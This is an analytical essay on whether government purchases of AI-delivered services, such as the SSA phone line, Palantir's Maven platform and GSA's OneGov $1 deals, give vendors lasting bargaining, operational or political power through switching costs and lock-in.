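# Whether public spending on AI-delivered services transfers power to vendors

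## What governments buy and what vendor power means

Governments increasingly pay private companies for services in which an AI system does much of the work. One example is the national telephone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays retirement and disability benefits. The line has run on a cloud platform from Amazon Web Services since August 2024, according to Government Executive's *In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times* (2025). A chatbot on the platform answers 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The second figure may be too high, because until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response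 as a call in at least one of its measures. AARP, the association for older Americans, reports that automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025.

The phone line is an AI-delivered service, meaning a publicly funded service in which a vendor's AI system does a substantial part of the work, for officials or for the public. Software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims and face matching at airport security also fit this definition. Consultants' advice on AI strategy and supercomputers for weather forecasts do not, though spending totals often include both. A vendor is a company that sells an AI model, a platform or an AI-run service to a government, and the incumbent is the vendor that holds the current contract. The question is whether government spending on AI-delivered services gives vendors lasting power over prices, policy and how public services run.

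Much depends on what exactly the government has bought. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is a review of 13 purchases at four federal agencies by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Some agencies bought AI as a product, such as a piece of software. More often they bought it as a service, meaning that the vendor supplies the capability and its outputs on a continuing basis. Most of the 44 contracts and agreements that the auditors read were for services, and most of the software licences covered programs of this rented kind. Officials had reasons for the preference. A model's reliability can decline over time, so someone has to keep testing and adjusting it, and officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems said that the vendor's service affected results more than the algorithm did. (GAO chose the 13 for variety,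 so "most" describes the sample and not the whole government.)

Renting software gives the vendor more power because the agency loses the function on the day the contract ends, whereas an agency that owns a working copy can keep using it for a while, even as it ages. But renting also makes it easier to leave a vendor that falls behind, because the agency has invested less in any one system. A senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, made this argument to the auditors by comparing AI to the search engines of the early 2000s, saying that nobody should commit to the equivalent of AltaVista just before a Google arrives.

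### The life of a public contract

Before awarding a contract, officials work out what they need, study the market and publish an invitation to bid. *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) is one such invitation from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, for an AI assistant that would guide people through major life events, starting with a return to work. The department published it on 18 August and gave companies until 12 September to reply.

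Officials then award the contract, either by comparing rival bids or by making a sole-source award, which goes to one vendor without inviting others. The British department held an open competition for a contract with an estimated value of £0. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later announced that the department had selected it to help build and pilot the assistant. After the award, the vendor does the work while officials monitor it. The British contract's planned term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. When a term ends, the government can extend or renew the contract, open it to rivals again (rebidding), or drop the service. American contracts often have a base period followed by several option years, which the agency may take up or decline.

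Some purchases skip steps in the usual buying process. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and found that the vendor had added a chatbot without being asked. Agencies also order from umbrella contracts, under which vendors have already qualified and agreed prices. This saves months but limits what an agency can ask for. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they had bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract to meet a deadline. The contract's terms gave them no way to make the vendor test the tool after the award.

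An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, because refusing a vendor's terms gets harder once a service depends on that vendor. The Army received proposals for AI targeting software on a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year in licence fees. It refused and looked for a cheaper arrangement.

### Switching cost, lock-in, hold-up and capture

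Switching cost is everything a government must spend or lose to replace one vendor with another, beyond the new vendor's price. The Social Security Administration (SSA) moved its phone line to Amazon's platform after abandoning Verizon's, which it had used for ten months, because of continuing problems. By March 2025 it had paid Verizon over $160 million, according to an earlier audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). Staying with Verizon would not have recovered most of that money, so it is a loss but hardly a switching cost. The loss of the agency's staff-scheduling software is a better example. Martin O'Malley, then commissioner, told Government Executive that the agency gave up its separate scheduling tool because keeping it would have delayed the move by 90 days. A year later an agency spokesperson said that Amazon's system still lacked key functions for managing call-centre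 staff.

A buyer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a vendor it would otherwise leave. The agency was not locked in to Verizon for its phone line, since it did leave. It is less clear whether the agency could leave Amazon as easily, because in fiscal 2025 it moved all 1,231 of its field offices onto the same platform, which must make leaving harder.

Lock-in is hard to prove because satisfied customers also stay, so someone has to show that the agency wanted to leave. Not every exit is evidence against lock-in, either. At least three of the 13 systems that GAO reviewed have since closed, but one of them, a Department of Veterans Affairs tool for spotting suicide risk in survey responses, had never entered production. An agency can drop a pilot much more easily than a service that thousands of people use every day and that somebody else would have to take over.

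Hold-up means using the other side's dependence to extract better terms after the contract has begun. The Army's $300,000 quote, however steep, was not hold-up, because the Army did not yet depend on any vendor. A government can also hold up a vendor by pressing for a discount after the vendor has built something only that government can use.

Capture occurs when a vendor's influence leads officials to consistently serve its interest instead of the public's. Showing capture requires a pattern of decisions favouring the vendor that the public interest cannot explain, and evidence that the vendor's influence produced it. People sometimes use the word too loosely, for any cosy contract renewal. An official who renews a poor contract because replacing it would cost more than it would save is locked in, but may still be serving the public well.

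### How much governments spend

Counts by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, give an idea of the scale of US federal AI spending. The latest, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), examines federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and compares them with two earlier batches.

| Dataset | Contracts dated | Obligated | Potential value |
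|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

An obligation is a binding promise to pay. Potential value is the total an agency could owe if it used every option in a contract. For example, a $10 million contract with three option years at $1 million each has a potential value of $13 million, according to USAspending, the federal government's spending database. In the 2026 dataset, agencies had obligated about 8 cents for every dollar of potential value.

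The gap between contract ceilings and obligated money can be wider still. In the 2024 dataset, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) found 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million, and agencies had not yet obligated any money to them. Together, those 251 contracts make up about $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion. A ceiling allows the government to spend up to that amount but commits it to very little, so the $91.8 billion is a poor guide to what vendors have won.

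The growth rate needs care as well. The datasets carry the names of single years but cover periods of different length, and the last one spans two and a half years. Spread over the months, the rise in obligations from the 2024 dataset to the 2026 one is somewhere between fourfold and sevenfold, and not the nearly elevenfold that the raw totals suggest. (The range is wide because the two reports disagree about when the middle period began.)

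The keyword method misses AI that arrives inside something else, like GSA's unrequested chatbot, and it would catch the Social Security phone platform only if the contract description happened to include "AI". It also counts the full value of a contract in which AI plays a small part. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market-research service GovWin, puts obligations for those three fiscal years at $5.6 billion, with growth of just 6% over the period. That total is far higher than the Brookings count for much the same period, but the growth hardly amounts to a boom. I would not rely on any single total, though all of them are in the billions.

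The Brookings totals mostly measure military purchasing and give little information about services to citizens. Defence accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9%, of the potential value in the 2026 dataset, which leaves about $1 billion for all other federal agencies combined over two and a half years. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) puts the Department of Commerce at $197 million, Health and Human Services at $138 million and NASA at $45 million. Spending on health or benefits could grow several times over and barely change the total. The dataset excludes state and city contracts.

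*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the established firms that dominate contract value, while 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts. The researchers see the many small vendors as a sign of health. It may be, but a small vendor with one contract may not be able to replace a large one, and agencies awarded a significant number of the contracts without competition. However, a large share at one date does not by itself show lasting power, because the largest vendors have changed quickly. Only one of the ten largest vendors in the 2022 dataset was still in the top ten for new awards in the 2024 dataset, and Palantir, which led the new awards, had no contract in the earlier data.

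British spending is smaller and less military. Piggott (2026), in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, counts 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and October 2026, of which the Ministry of Defence accounts for about 12%. Awards came to £1.18 billion in 2025 and to either £1.54 billion or £1.59 billion (the tracker gives both figures) in roughly the first ten months of 2026. These are also keyword counts, and the totals depend heavily on definitions. Pollard (2026), in *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026*, gives only £699 million for 2025, although both counts come from the same research firm, Tussell. Microsoft and Palantir together hold about a third of the value since 2018, but nearly all of Microsoft's share is for one £1 billion supercomputer for the national weather service. Some awards also cover several years (Computing, *UK government has awarded £573m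 in AI contracts this year*), so an award is not the same as a year's spending.

### Three kinds of power, and compared with what

Bargaining power is power over price and terms. It has moved to a vendor when an agency pays the incumbent more, or accepts worse terms, than it would if it were free to switch. A higher price at renewal does not prove this, because the product may have improved. GSA officials told GAO that they test new versions of AI models to see whether the new versions justify prices that are often much higher. To know whether it has lost bargaining power, an agency also has to find out what other vendors would charge for the same work, including the cost of moving to them.

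Operational power is power over whether and how a service runs. Any contractor has some simply by doing the work. It shows most clearly in a conflict, when officials cannot get a change they want or cannot reverse a vendor's change they oppose. FEMA had a mild conflict of this kind over a system that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials could not share the system's outputs with other federal and state agencies because they had not secured the data rights when they awarded the contract. Social Security depends on the vendor of its phone line, with no conflict so far. Staff take their performance figures from the vendor's platform and meet with the vendor when the numbers don't match, but the inspector general recalculated the figures from the platform's data and found them accurate.

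The comparison for operational power is with in-house provision, which can also depend on vendors. California's Office of Data and Innovation built AskCA, an assistant for finding state services, but worked with Anthropic on its knowledge base, according to *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services* (2026). The British government built Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations, and runs it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes. Both governments keep the design and the staff who understand it, but rely on an outside company for part of the system. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* advises that even large, capable governments will realistically end up with a blend of building, buying and customising. So the choice is usually between more and less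 dependence on vendors. In-house provision also has drawbacks, and full control of a service does not ensure that it works well.

Political power is power over laws, budgets and procurement rules. It has moved to a vendor when the vendor obtains a decision that it would not have obtained without its public contracts. For example, an agency's officials might lobby for the rule their supplier prefers, or a legislature might protect a budget line that the agency wanted to cut. Lobbying alone shows only that someone tried to influence a decision. Nobody can directly observe how much influence the vendor would have had if it had never sold to the government, so the nearest substitute is a comparison with similar firms that have no contracts.

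The comparison matters more for some companies than for others. Palantir earned $2.4 billion, about 53.7% of its revenue, from government contracts in 2025, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. Without those contracts it would be a much smaller firm with less to spend on influence, although its reliance on public customers also gives it more to lose by angering them. An AI developer that earns most of its money from private customers could afford lobbyists, and ministers would talk to it, even if it had no public contracts. Its success in shaping AI law would therefore be weak evidence that procurement had given it power.

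## How a vendor becomes hard to replace

Ten vendors may bid for an agency's contract, but a year after it is signed, only one may be able to do the work at short notice. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), called this change the fundamental transformation. He traced it to investments that are worth far more inside one business relationship than outside it. The vendor's engineers learn how the agency keeps its files, the agency's staff learn the vendor's system, and the two sides develop a shorthand. People build up much of this knowledge by doing the work, and a rival has none of it when the contract comes up for renewal.

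In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson describes such investments as specific assets, which lose some of their value when moved to another use or user. They turn a competition among many bidders into an exchange between very few parties, both during the contract and at renewal. Generic goods don't have this effect, because an agency that buys laptops from one firm this year can buy them from another next year without losing anything.

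The change matters because no contract can cover everything. Suppose a legislature alters the rules for a benefit and the agency needs its claims software updated. The agency and the vendor could both gain from the update, but each wants as much of the gain as it can get. Williamson expected the two sides to make some useful changes only after costly haggling, and never to propose others because neither wants the argument.

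The vendor depends on the buyer too, since it has also spent effort on things it can't sell elsewhere. The side that would lose less if the relationship ended has more power. Williamson also allowed for trust, because people who have dealt with each other for years may refuse to exploit a loophole. And the buyer can make the assets less specific by asking for a more standard product, though that product will do the job less well.

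### What lock-in does to the price

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on switching costs, sets out a simple two-period model. Two identical vendors compete for one buyer, who needs the service in both periods. Each vendor's cost is c per period, and the buyer incurs a switching cost of s if it changes vendors after the first period. The vendors can't commit in period one to a price for period two.

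In period two, the vendor that lost period one will bid as low as its cost, c. Switching to that vendor would cost the buyer a further s, so the incumbent can keep the contract at any price up to c + s. Winning period one is therefore worth a later profit of s, and competition for that profit pushes the opening bid down to c − s. Over both periods the buyer pays (c − s) + (c + s) = 2c, the same as it would with no switching cost.

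Suppose each vendor's cost is 10 a period and the switching cost is 4. The incumbent can then charge just under 14, rounded here to 14, in period two. Competing vendors know this and bid 6 in period one, because the winner will recover the loss of 4 in period two. The agency pays 20 in total, the same as it would without lock-in. If a sole bidder charges 10 in period one, the agency gets no early discount to offset the later 14 and pays 24 in total. A sole bidder might well charge more than 10 in period one, but that would be ordinary monopoly pricing, which doesn't require lock-in.

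| Situation | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Switching cost of 4, competing vendors | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Switching cost of 4, sole bidder charging 10 at entry | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Vendors expect a switching cost of 1, but it is 4 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Vendors expect a switching cost of 4, but it is 1 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Officials compare only entry prices | just under 9 | 14 | just under 23 |

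Even when the total stays at 20, lock-in weakens the agency's position in period two. Suppose the contract fixes the second price at 10. The incumbent can still answer requests slowly, refuse to export records or restrict how officials use the system. As long as the harm to the agency is worth less than 4, leaving costs more than staying. Farrell and Klemperer note that vendors can exploit locked-in buyers through low quality as well as high prices, and that agreeing on the price in advance doesn't easily solve this if quality is hard to specify in a contract.

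Competing vendors would still lower their opening bids to gain this leverage. The agency gets that compensation early, as money, and gives up control later. The officials who sign the contract may enjoy the discount, while their successors and the people who use the service put up with the poor terms. A government can therefore pay a fair price over the life of a contract and still hand operational power to the vendor.

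The result that the total price doesn't rise assumes, among other things, that vendors foresee the switching cost. The buyer doesn't have to foresee it in this model, because competition between far-sighted vendors gives it the discount anyway. If vendors expect a switching cost of 1 and it turns out to be 4, they bid 9 and the winner later charges 14. This mistake seems quite likely with a new technology, since much of the cost builds up during use. Vendors can also overestimate the switching cost, and those that give deep discounts to lock in an agency will lose money if leaving turns out to be easy.

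The model also requires several bidders who can afford a loss in period one. If a small firm can't bid below 10, a rich rival can win by bidding slightly less, and the agency pays nearly 24 in total. Farrell and Klemperer list limited cash as one reason later profits may not come back to buyers as early discounts. Another is that vendors may spend the expected profit on marketing. AI companies have shown that they can afford low entry prices by offering US federal agencies $1 deals.

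Finally, at least when the vendors' switching costs differ, the argument assumes that officials care about later years. Suppose one vendor's product is easy to leave, with a switching cost of 1, and the other's has a switching cost of 4. The easy-to-leave vendor breaks even by charging 9 in the first year and 11 in the second. If officials compare only the entry prices, the other vendor can win by bidding just under 9 and then charge 14. If they compared both years, it would have to bid 6. Public budgets often run year by year and officials change posts, so this assumption looks weaker for governments than for a firm spending its own money.

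Farrell and Klemperer thought switching costs were more likely to raise prices than lower them. They based this mostly on richer models than the one above, and wrote that they knew of no convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits.

### Federal mainframes in the 1970s

Some of the best evidence on governments comes from an older technology, the mainframe computer. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, studied US federal mainframe purchases between 1972 and 1983. He compared successive equipment inventories to work out what each agency office had bought and what it already owned. His main analysis covers 559 purchases, or 613 in a broader version, from five vendors: Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Sperry-Univac. He left out offices that already had systems from more than one vendor, so that any incumbency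 advantage would belong to a single firm.

Greenstein used a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each vendor j a score u(j) for each purchase and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(u(j)) / [exp(u(1)) + exp(u(2)) + … + exp(u(5))]

A vendor's score depends on whether the office already has one of its systems, the size and age of that equipment, and the type of office and job the purchase is for. Fitting the model to the purchases shows how much each factor adds to the score.

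In Greenstein's data, having a vendor's system on site raised the odds of choosing that vendor again more than fivefold, with the other measured factors held equal. The amount of equipment mattered much less. This pattern could reflect a one-time switching cost, such as learning a new operating system. It could also be that switching costs were not very important and agencies often stayed with a vendor because it suited them. Greenstein acknowledges that his data can't fully separate the two explanations.

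Greenstein found that federal offices with an IBM system bought from IBM again only 56% of the time, compared with about 90% in surveys of private companies. Earlier explanations were political, since people in federal computing believed that Jack Brooks, an influential congressman, held up purchases from IBM. Greenstein looked at which IBM machines the offices had. Owners of IBM's old 1400 series had few compatible upgrades, so moving to the company's newer 360 and 370 machines meant converting their programs or running them through an emulator that made poor use of the new hardware. Owners of a 360 or 370 could upgrade without doing either.

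An office with an IBM 360 or 370 had roughly ten times the odds of buying from IBM again as an office with only older IBM machines, where IBM had almost no advantage as the incumbent. Both groups had dealt with IBM before, so the business relationship alone can't explain the difference. Compatibility probably explains much of it, although offices with newer machines may also have had needs that IBM was better at meeting.

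Agencies sometimes counted switching costs when comparing bids. Evaluators could add the estimated cost of conversion to a challenger's bid, so the challenger won only if the total was below the incumbent's price. Agencies complained that the General Services Administration's stricter procedures left out conversion costs and led to unnecessary switching. Other critics argued that counting these costs made it too easy to restrict competition. Both complaints have some force, because an agency that ignores conversion costs can buy a cheap machine and then spend heavily to move onto it, while counting the costs in full protects the incumbent.

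In a companion article, *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (1995), Greenstein used federal agencies' own studies of the cost of changing vendors. He concluded that mainframes of the late 1970s had many features associated with lock-in, but that many other factors weakened it. Lock-in mattered in several well-documented cases, but he could not tell whether it mattered in most. So installing a vendor's system may not always lock an agency in.

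The 1400 series is a useful comparison for AI because AI vendors also replace their products often. If an agency has to retest everything when the incumbent retires a model, switching to a rival's model adds less work than it otherwise would. The incumbent's advantage is greatest when its new models work with everything the agency built around the old ones.

### Where switching costs arise in AI services

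Switching costs can be large even for ordinary office software. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. The department must therefore have put the cost of leaving above $112 million. That estimate may have been wrong, and an incumbent has an incentive to encourage a high one.

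In AI services, switching costs often begin with rights over data and outputs. An agency may have years of records, staff corrections and past results inside a vendor's system. If it can't hand them to a new vendor, the new system starts with less to work from. FEMA had trouble sharing its damage assessments because a contract didn't secure the data rights it needed. Paying for the work may not solve this, because the government's rights can depend on how the vendor developed the product and who funded it. GAO also found that the agencies it reviewed did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, including lessons about data rights, which makes it easier for one office to repeat another's mistake.

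Integrations add to the cost of replacing a vendor. An AI system that helps decide claims has to read case files, check identities and write results back to older software, and changing vendors means rebuilding each connection. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites a custom US Navy cloud that could not move off Microsoft's Azure without a rebuild. An agency that uses an AI system only to draft letters has far fewer connections to replace.

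Governments' own security approval rules may be sensible, but they make it harder to switch vendors. A rival's model may be ready to use, but officials can't put it on a classified network until someone has cleared it, and the agency needs the incumbent until then. Bright and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to test alternatives or share experience between programmes, and that only some companies and engineers have clearance.

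The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. People who use a model every day learn its quirks and get a feel for when to trust its answers. That knowledge may be wrong for another model, even a better one. Bright and colleagues expect this to make staff reluctant to switch, especially in military work where a failure could be very serious. Technical staff also become specialists in one vendor's tools.

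### How well prompts and agents transfer

Agencies also build up prompts, the written instructions they give a model for doing a job. Staff or software can tune a prompt by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best on a set of tests. A prompt tuned this way may suit one model but not another. Researchers measured this effect repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models and tried each prompt on the others, using 400 questions from a difficult test of reading and inference. On average, a borrowed prompt lowered a model's accuracy by 1.4% compared with its ordinary, untuned prompt, so the benefit of tuning generally didn't transfer, but borrowing a prompt did little harm. The model gave the same answer with either prompt on 90.4% of the questions. The other tenth could matter a good deal to a benefits agency, because two systems with nearly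 equal accuracy may turn down different people.

In other experiments, more of the benefit carried over. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts tuned for other models. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from 14.49% to 17.59% with a prompt from a weaker model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts that make creative writing more varied. Prompts tuned for a small Qwen model improved two larger Qwen models on all six measures, but prompts from other developers' models gave the small model only 64–67% of the gain in diversity that its own prompts gave.

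Some prompts clearly failed when moved to another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to the minimum that a model needed. One model's shortened prompt failed on all five of the others, though another model did well with prompts from almost any of them. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for sorting tangled group chats into separate conversations. Some prompts that had improved one model's results made another do worse than it had with the untuned prompt.

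Customisation that isn't written in words is even less portable. A soft prompt is a string of numbers learned for one model, and it may not fit the internal dimensions of another. *Don't Start Over* (2026) had to train a separate conversion step to move soft prompts between models. An agency with instructions in plain English can at least try them on a rival's model the same day.

The few results on long conversations and on agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps, often with other software) are fairly reassuring. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) swapped the model inside an agent and measured how often it complied after putting it under pressure. The rates for three models ranged from 93.8% to 97.1%. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), changing models halfway through a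 conversation changed scores on a question-answering test by at most about 0.04, and sometimes raised them. Switching between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference.

That last result gives the incumbent a small advantage, similar to the one IBM had with its 360 family, because an agency can move to the same vendor's next model with less disruption. But this advantage isn't guaranteed. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned for a smaller "Flash" model raised the larger "Pro" model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%, while the Flash model reached 91% with the same method.

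These experiments use puzzles and standard tests, and several involve small models that a government might never buy. They don't show what happens to a disability claim with 200 pages of medical records. Still, the typical loss of accuracy is small enough that rewriting prompts probably isn't a large switching cost, though testing them may well be. An agency can't tell in advance which prompts will fail, so it has to check them all, which it can do only if it has its own test cases and knows what a correct answer looks like. If the vendor wrote the tests and keeps them, the agency must first write new ones.

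### Replacing the model but not the platform

Someone who doubts that AI creates much lock-in can make a good case from these results. Many models take and return text through similar interfaces. A software adapter can translate an agency's requests into each vendor's format, so changing the model need not mean rebuilding the service. Bright and colleagues report that the Pentagon's AI office used a data layer that worked with every operational system in a series of military exercises, regardless of vendor. I think the sceptic is mostly right about a staff assistant that summarises documents, provided the rival model already has security approval.

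The argument works less well for a platform that holds the data and connects everything, such as the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for command and control and for choosing targets. Maven combines information from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with tools for analysing it. According to Toh and Mullins, those tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The military could replace one of these models and still depend on the platform as much as before, though its difficulty in removing Claude suggests that even replacing a model can be slow.

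Taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. If the government owned the software, it could hire another company to maintain and improve it. Because Palantir owns it, a rival would have to build a substitute, move the data and retrain the users, and taxpayers might have to pay for that too.

However, the project has changed vendors before. Google was the main industry partner when Project Maven began in 2017, but it withdrew the following year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over the contract. Replacing a vendor was feasible when the project was a year old and far fewer operations relied on it. It would presumably be much harder now, but that doesn't prove the military is locked in to Palantir. Toh and Mullins, who want the government to rebuild its own technical capacity, make a strong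 case that the military depends on Palantir, but they don't show that it has tried to replace Maven and failed.

### France's attempt to replace Palantir

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, is a better test because the French government has said it wants to leave Palantir. The service has used Palantir's software since 2016 and renewed the contract in 2025, according to the Paris Guardian's *French spy agency ditches Palantir*, a republished report from the Russian state outlet RT. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June 2026 that a French company would take over, according to Euronews's *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm* (2026). The company is ChapsVision, and its platform is called ArgonOS. The announcement came only six months after the renewal (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown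 rival*).

Lecornu gave no date for the change. Palantir, which has an interest in making the move sound slow, said it was years away. On 31 August, Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026) described the replacement as ready and due to equip much of the French administration, beyond the DGSI. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a platform can be ready for sale long before a security service has moved ten years of work onto it.

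The DGSI may have renewed its Palantir contract in 2025 because it had no adequate alternative and was locked in, or because it needed to keep the service running while the government prepared to leave. Either way, France has to keep paying Palantir until the new platform can take over, and the expense of any overlap between the two is part of the switching cost. But choosing a replacement may already have improved France's bargaining position, because Palantir can no longer count on the next renewal.

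A government may also leave a vendor when the savings alone would not justify it. In the two-period example, an agency with a switching cost of 4 would stay if a rival could save it only 3. But if the agency also valued control over its intelligence systems at more than 1, it would leave.

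## Cheap introductory offers and the price at renewal

In August 2025, three leading AI developers offered their assistants to the US federal government for almost nothing. GSA (2025) announced on 6 August that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, including 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. On 12 August, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude for $1 per agency to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. On 21 August, GSA added Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

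These deals are part of OneGov, which GSA began in April 2025 to negotiate with software makers on behalf of the whole government. Agencies could already buy ChatGPT Enterprise through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, for $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 for what now cost $1.

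The two-period model predicts that vendors will sell at a loss when they enter the market and raise the price later. The OneGov prices fit the first part about as well as any prices could. Whether the second part holds depends on what the vendors charged when the introductory year ended.

GSA official Birgit Smeltzer, quoted in Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026), said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Fewer people probably use them. OpenAI counts just over one million users, including those in state and local governments. The difference matters because an agency comes to depend on a tool by using it, and can drop unused accounts without disruption.

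### What the savings figure measures

GSA (2026) put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion by September 2026, including about $1.4 billion from the AI deals. A spokesperson explained the method in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA subtracts the price paid from the commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where it has no transaction data, it adds savings that the vendors report.

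This method measures the agencies' discount from list price, not how much less they spent. Suppose the list price is $191 per account, and an agency that would never have paid $191,000 for 1,000 ChatGPT accounts accepts them all for $1. The method counts a saving of almost $191,000, though the agency's spending has risen by $1.

The total also looks high. GSA says the AI deals reached 3.5 million employees, so $1.4 billion comes to $400 each, or about two ChatGPT subscriptions at the old price. Perhaps many employees have access to several assistants, or GSA used a list price well above $191. List prices are an unreliable benchmark in any case. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) warns that prices on the Schedule vary so much that agencies risk overpaying.

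### Whether the discounts cost the government its leverage

Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies were giving up their bargaining power in exchange for a cheap first year. She wrote that the price makes a deal look low-risk, but the running costs and the dependence come later. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her conclusion: "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

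Tillipman is more worried about habit than about technical lock-in, which she doesn't claim the deals create. Employees store projects in an assistant and arrange their work around it, so an agency that changes vendors has to undo months of that work. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Employees might also keep using a tool after their agency withdraws it. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

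The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, calls this kind of entry pricing "buying in". The vendor bids below cost and expects to recover the loss later, through overpriced changes to the contract or through follow-on contracts. The rule allows low bids but directs contracting officers to keep the vendor from recovering its losses in those ways, and to get a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical. The price commitment is more useful here, because agencies rarely examine a vendor's costs when they buy commercial software.

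OneGov's first AI deals gave agencies little of that protection. Google's reseller told customers they would have to renew at a per-user price, and OpenAI's reseller said the price would depend on the number of users. A month before the three deals were due to end, GSA had announced no renewal terms. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to base their new prices on each agency's usage and to show their costs. This would make prices easier to check, but the vendor would also know how heavily the agency relies on its product.

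GSA responds that buying together gives the government more leverage. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies that buy separately duplicate work, accept different terms and lose the bargaining power of the whole government. In the Q&A on its *OneGov IT* page, GSA denies that the programme creates lock-in. It says agencies can still choose among products and must still follow the normal competition rules when placing orders.

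Stanton and Tillipman could both be right, since pooling helps most before anyone depends on the product. At renewal it helps only if GSA could plausibly move the users elsewhere, which gets harder as more of them come to rely on the product. The pooling under OneGov is also loose, because GSA negotiates the price but each agency decides whether to order. GSA therefore can't promise a vendor a million users in exchange for a better deal.

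### The first renewals

GSA's price list, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), gave these terms on 25 November 2026:

| Vendor | Price announced in August 2025 | Price in November 2026 | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off token prices | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off token prices | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

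AI developers measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often shorter than a word. GSA's *Buy SI* also lists xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency and Perplexity's search assistant at $0.25, both until March 2027.

OpenAI renewed first, on 10 September. OpenAI says in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that it is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and requires no minimum purchase. It extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, bringing the eligible workforce to about 23 million people. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's summary of the agreement adds some protections: OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, the two sides will assess progress after a year, and the government gets "most-favored" pricing, which ordinarily means that no comparable customer pays less.

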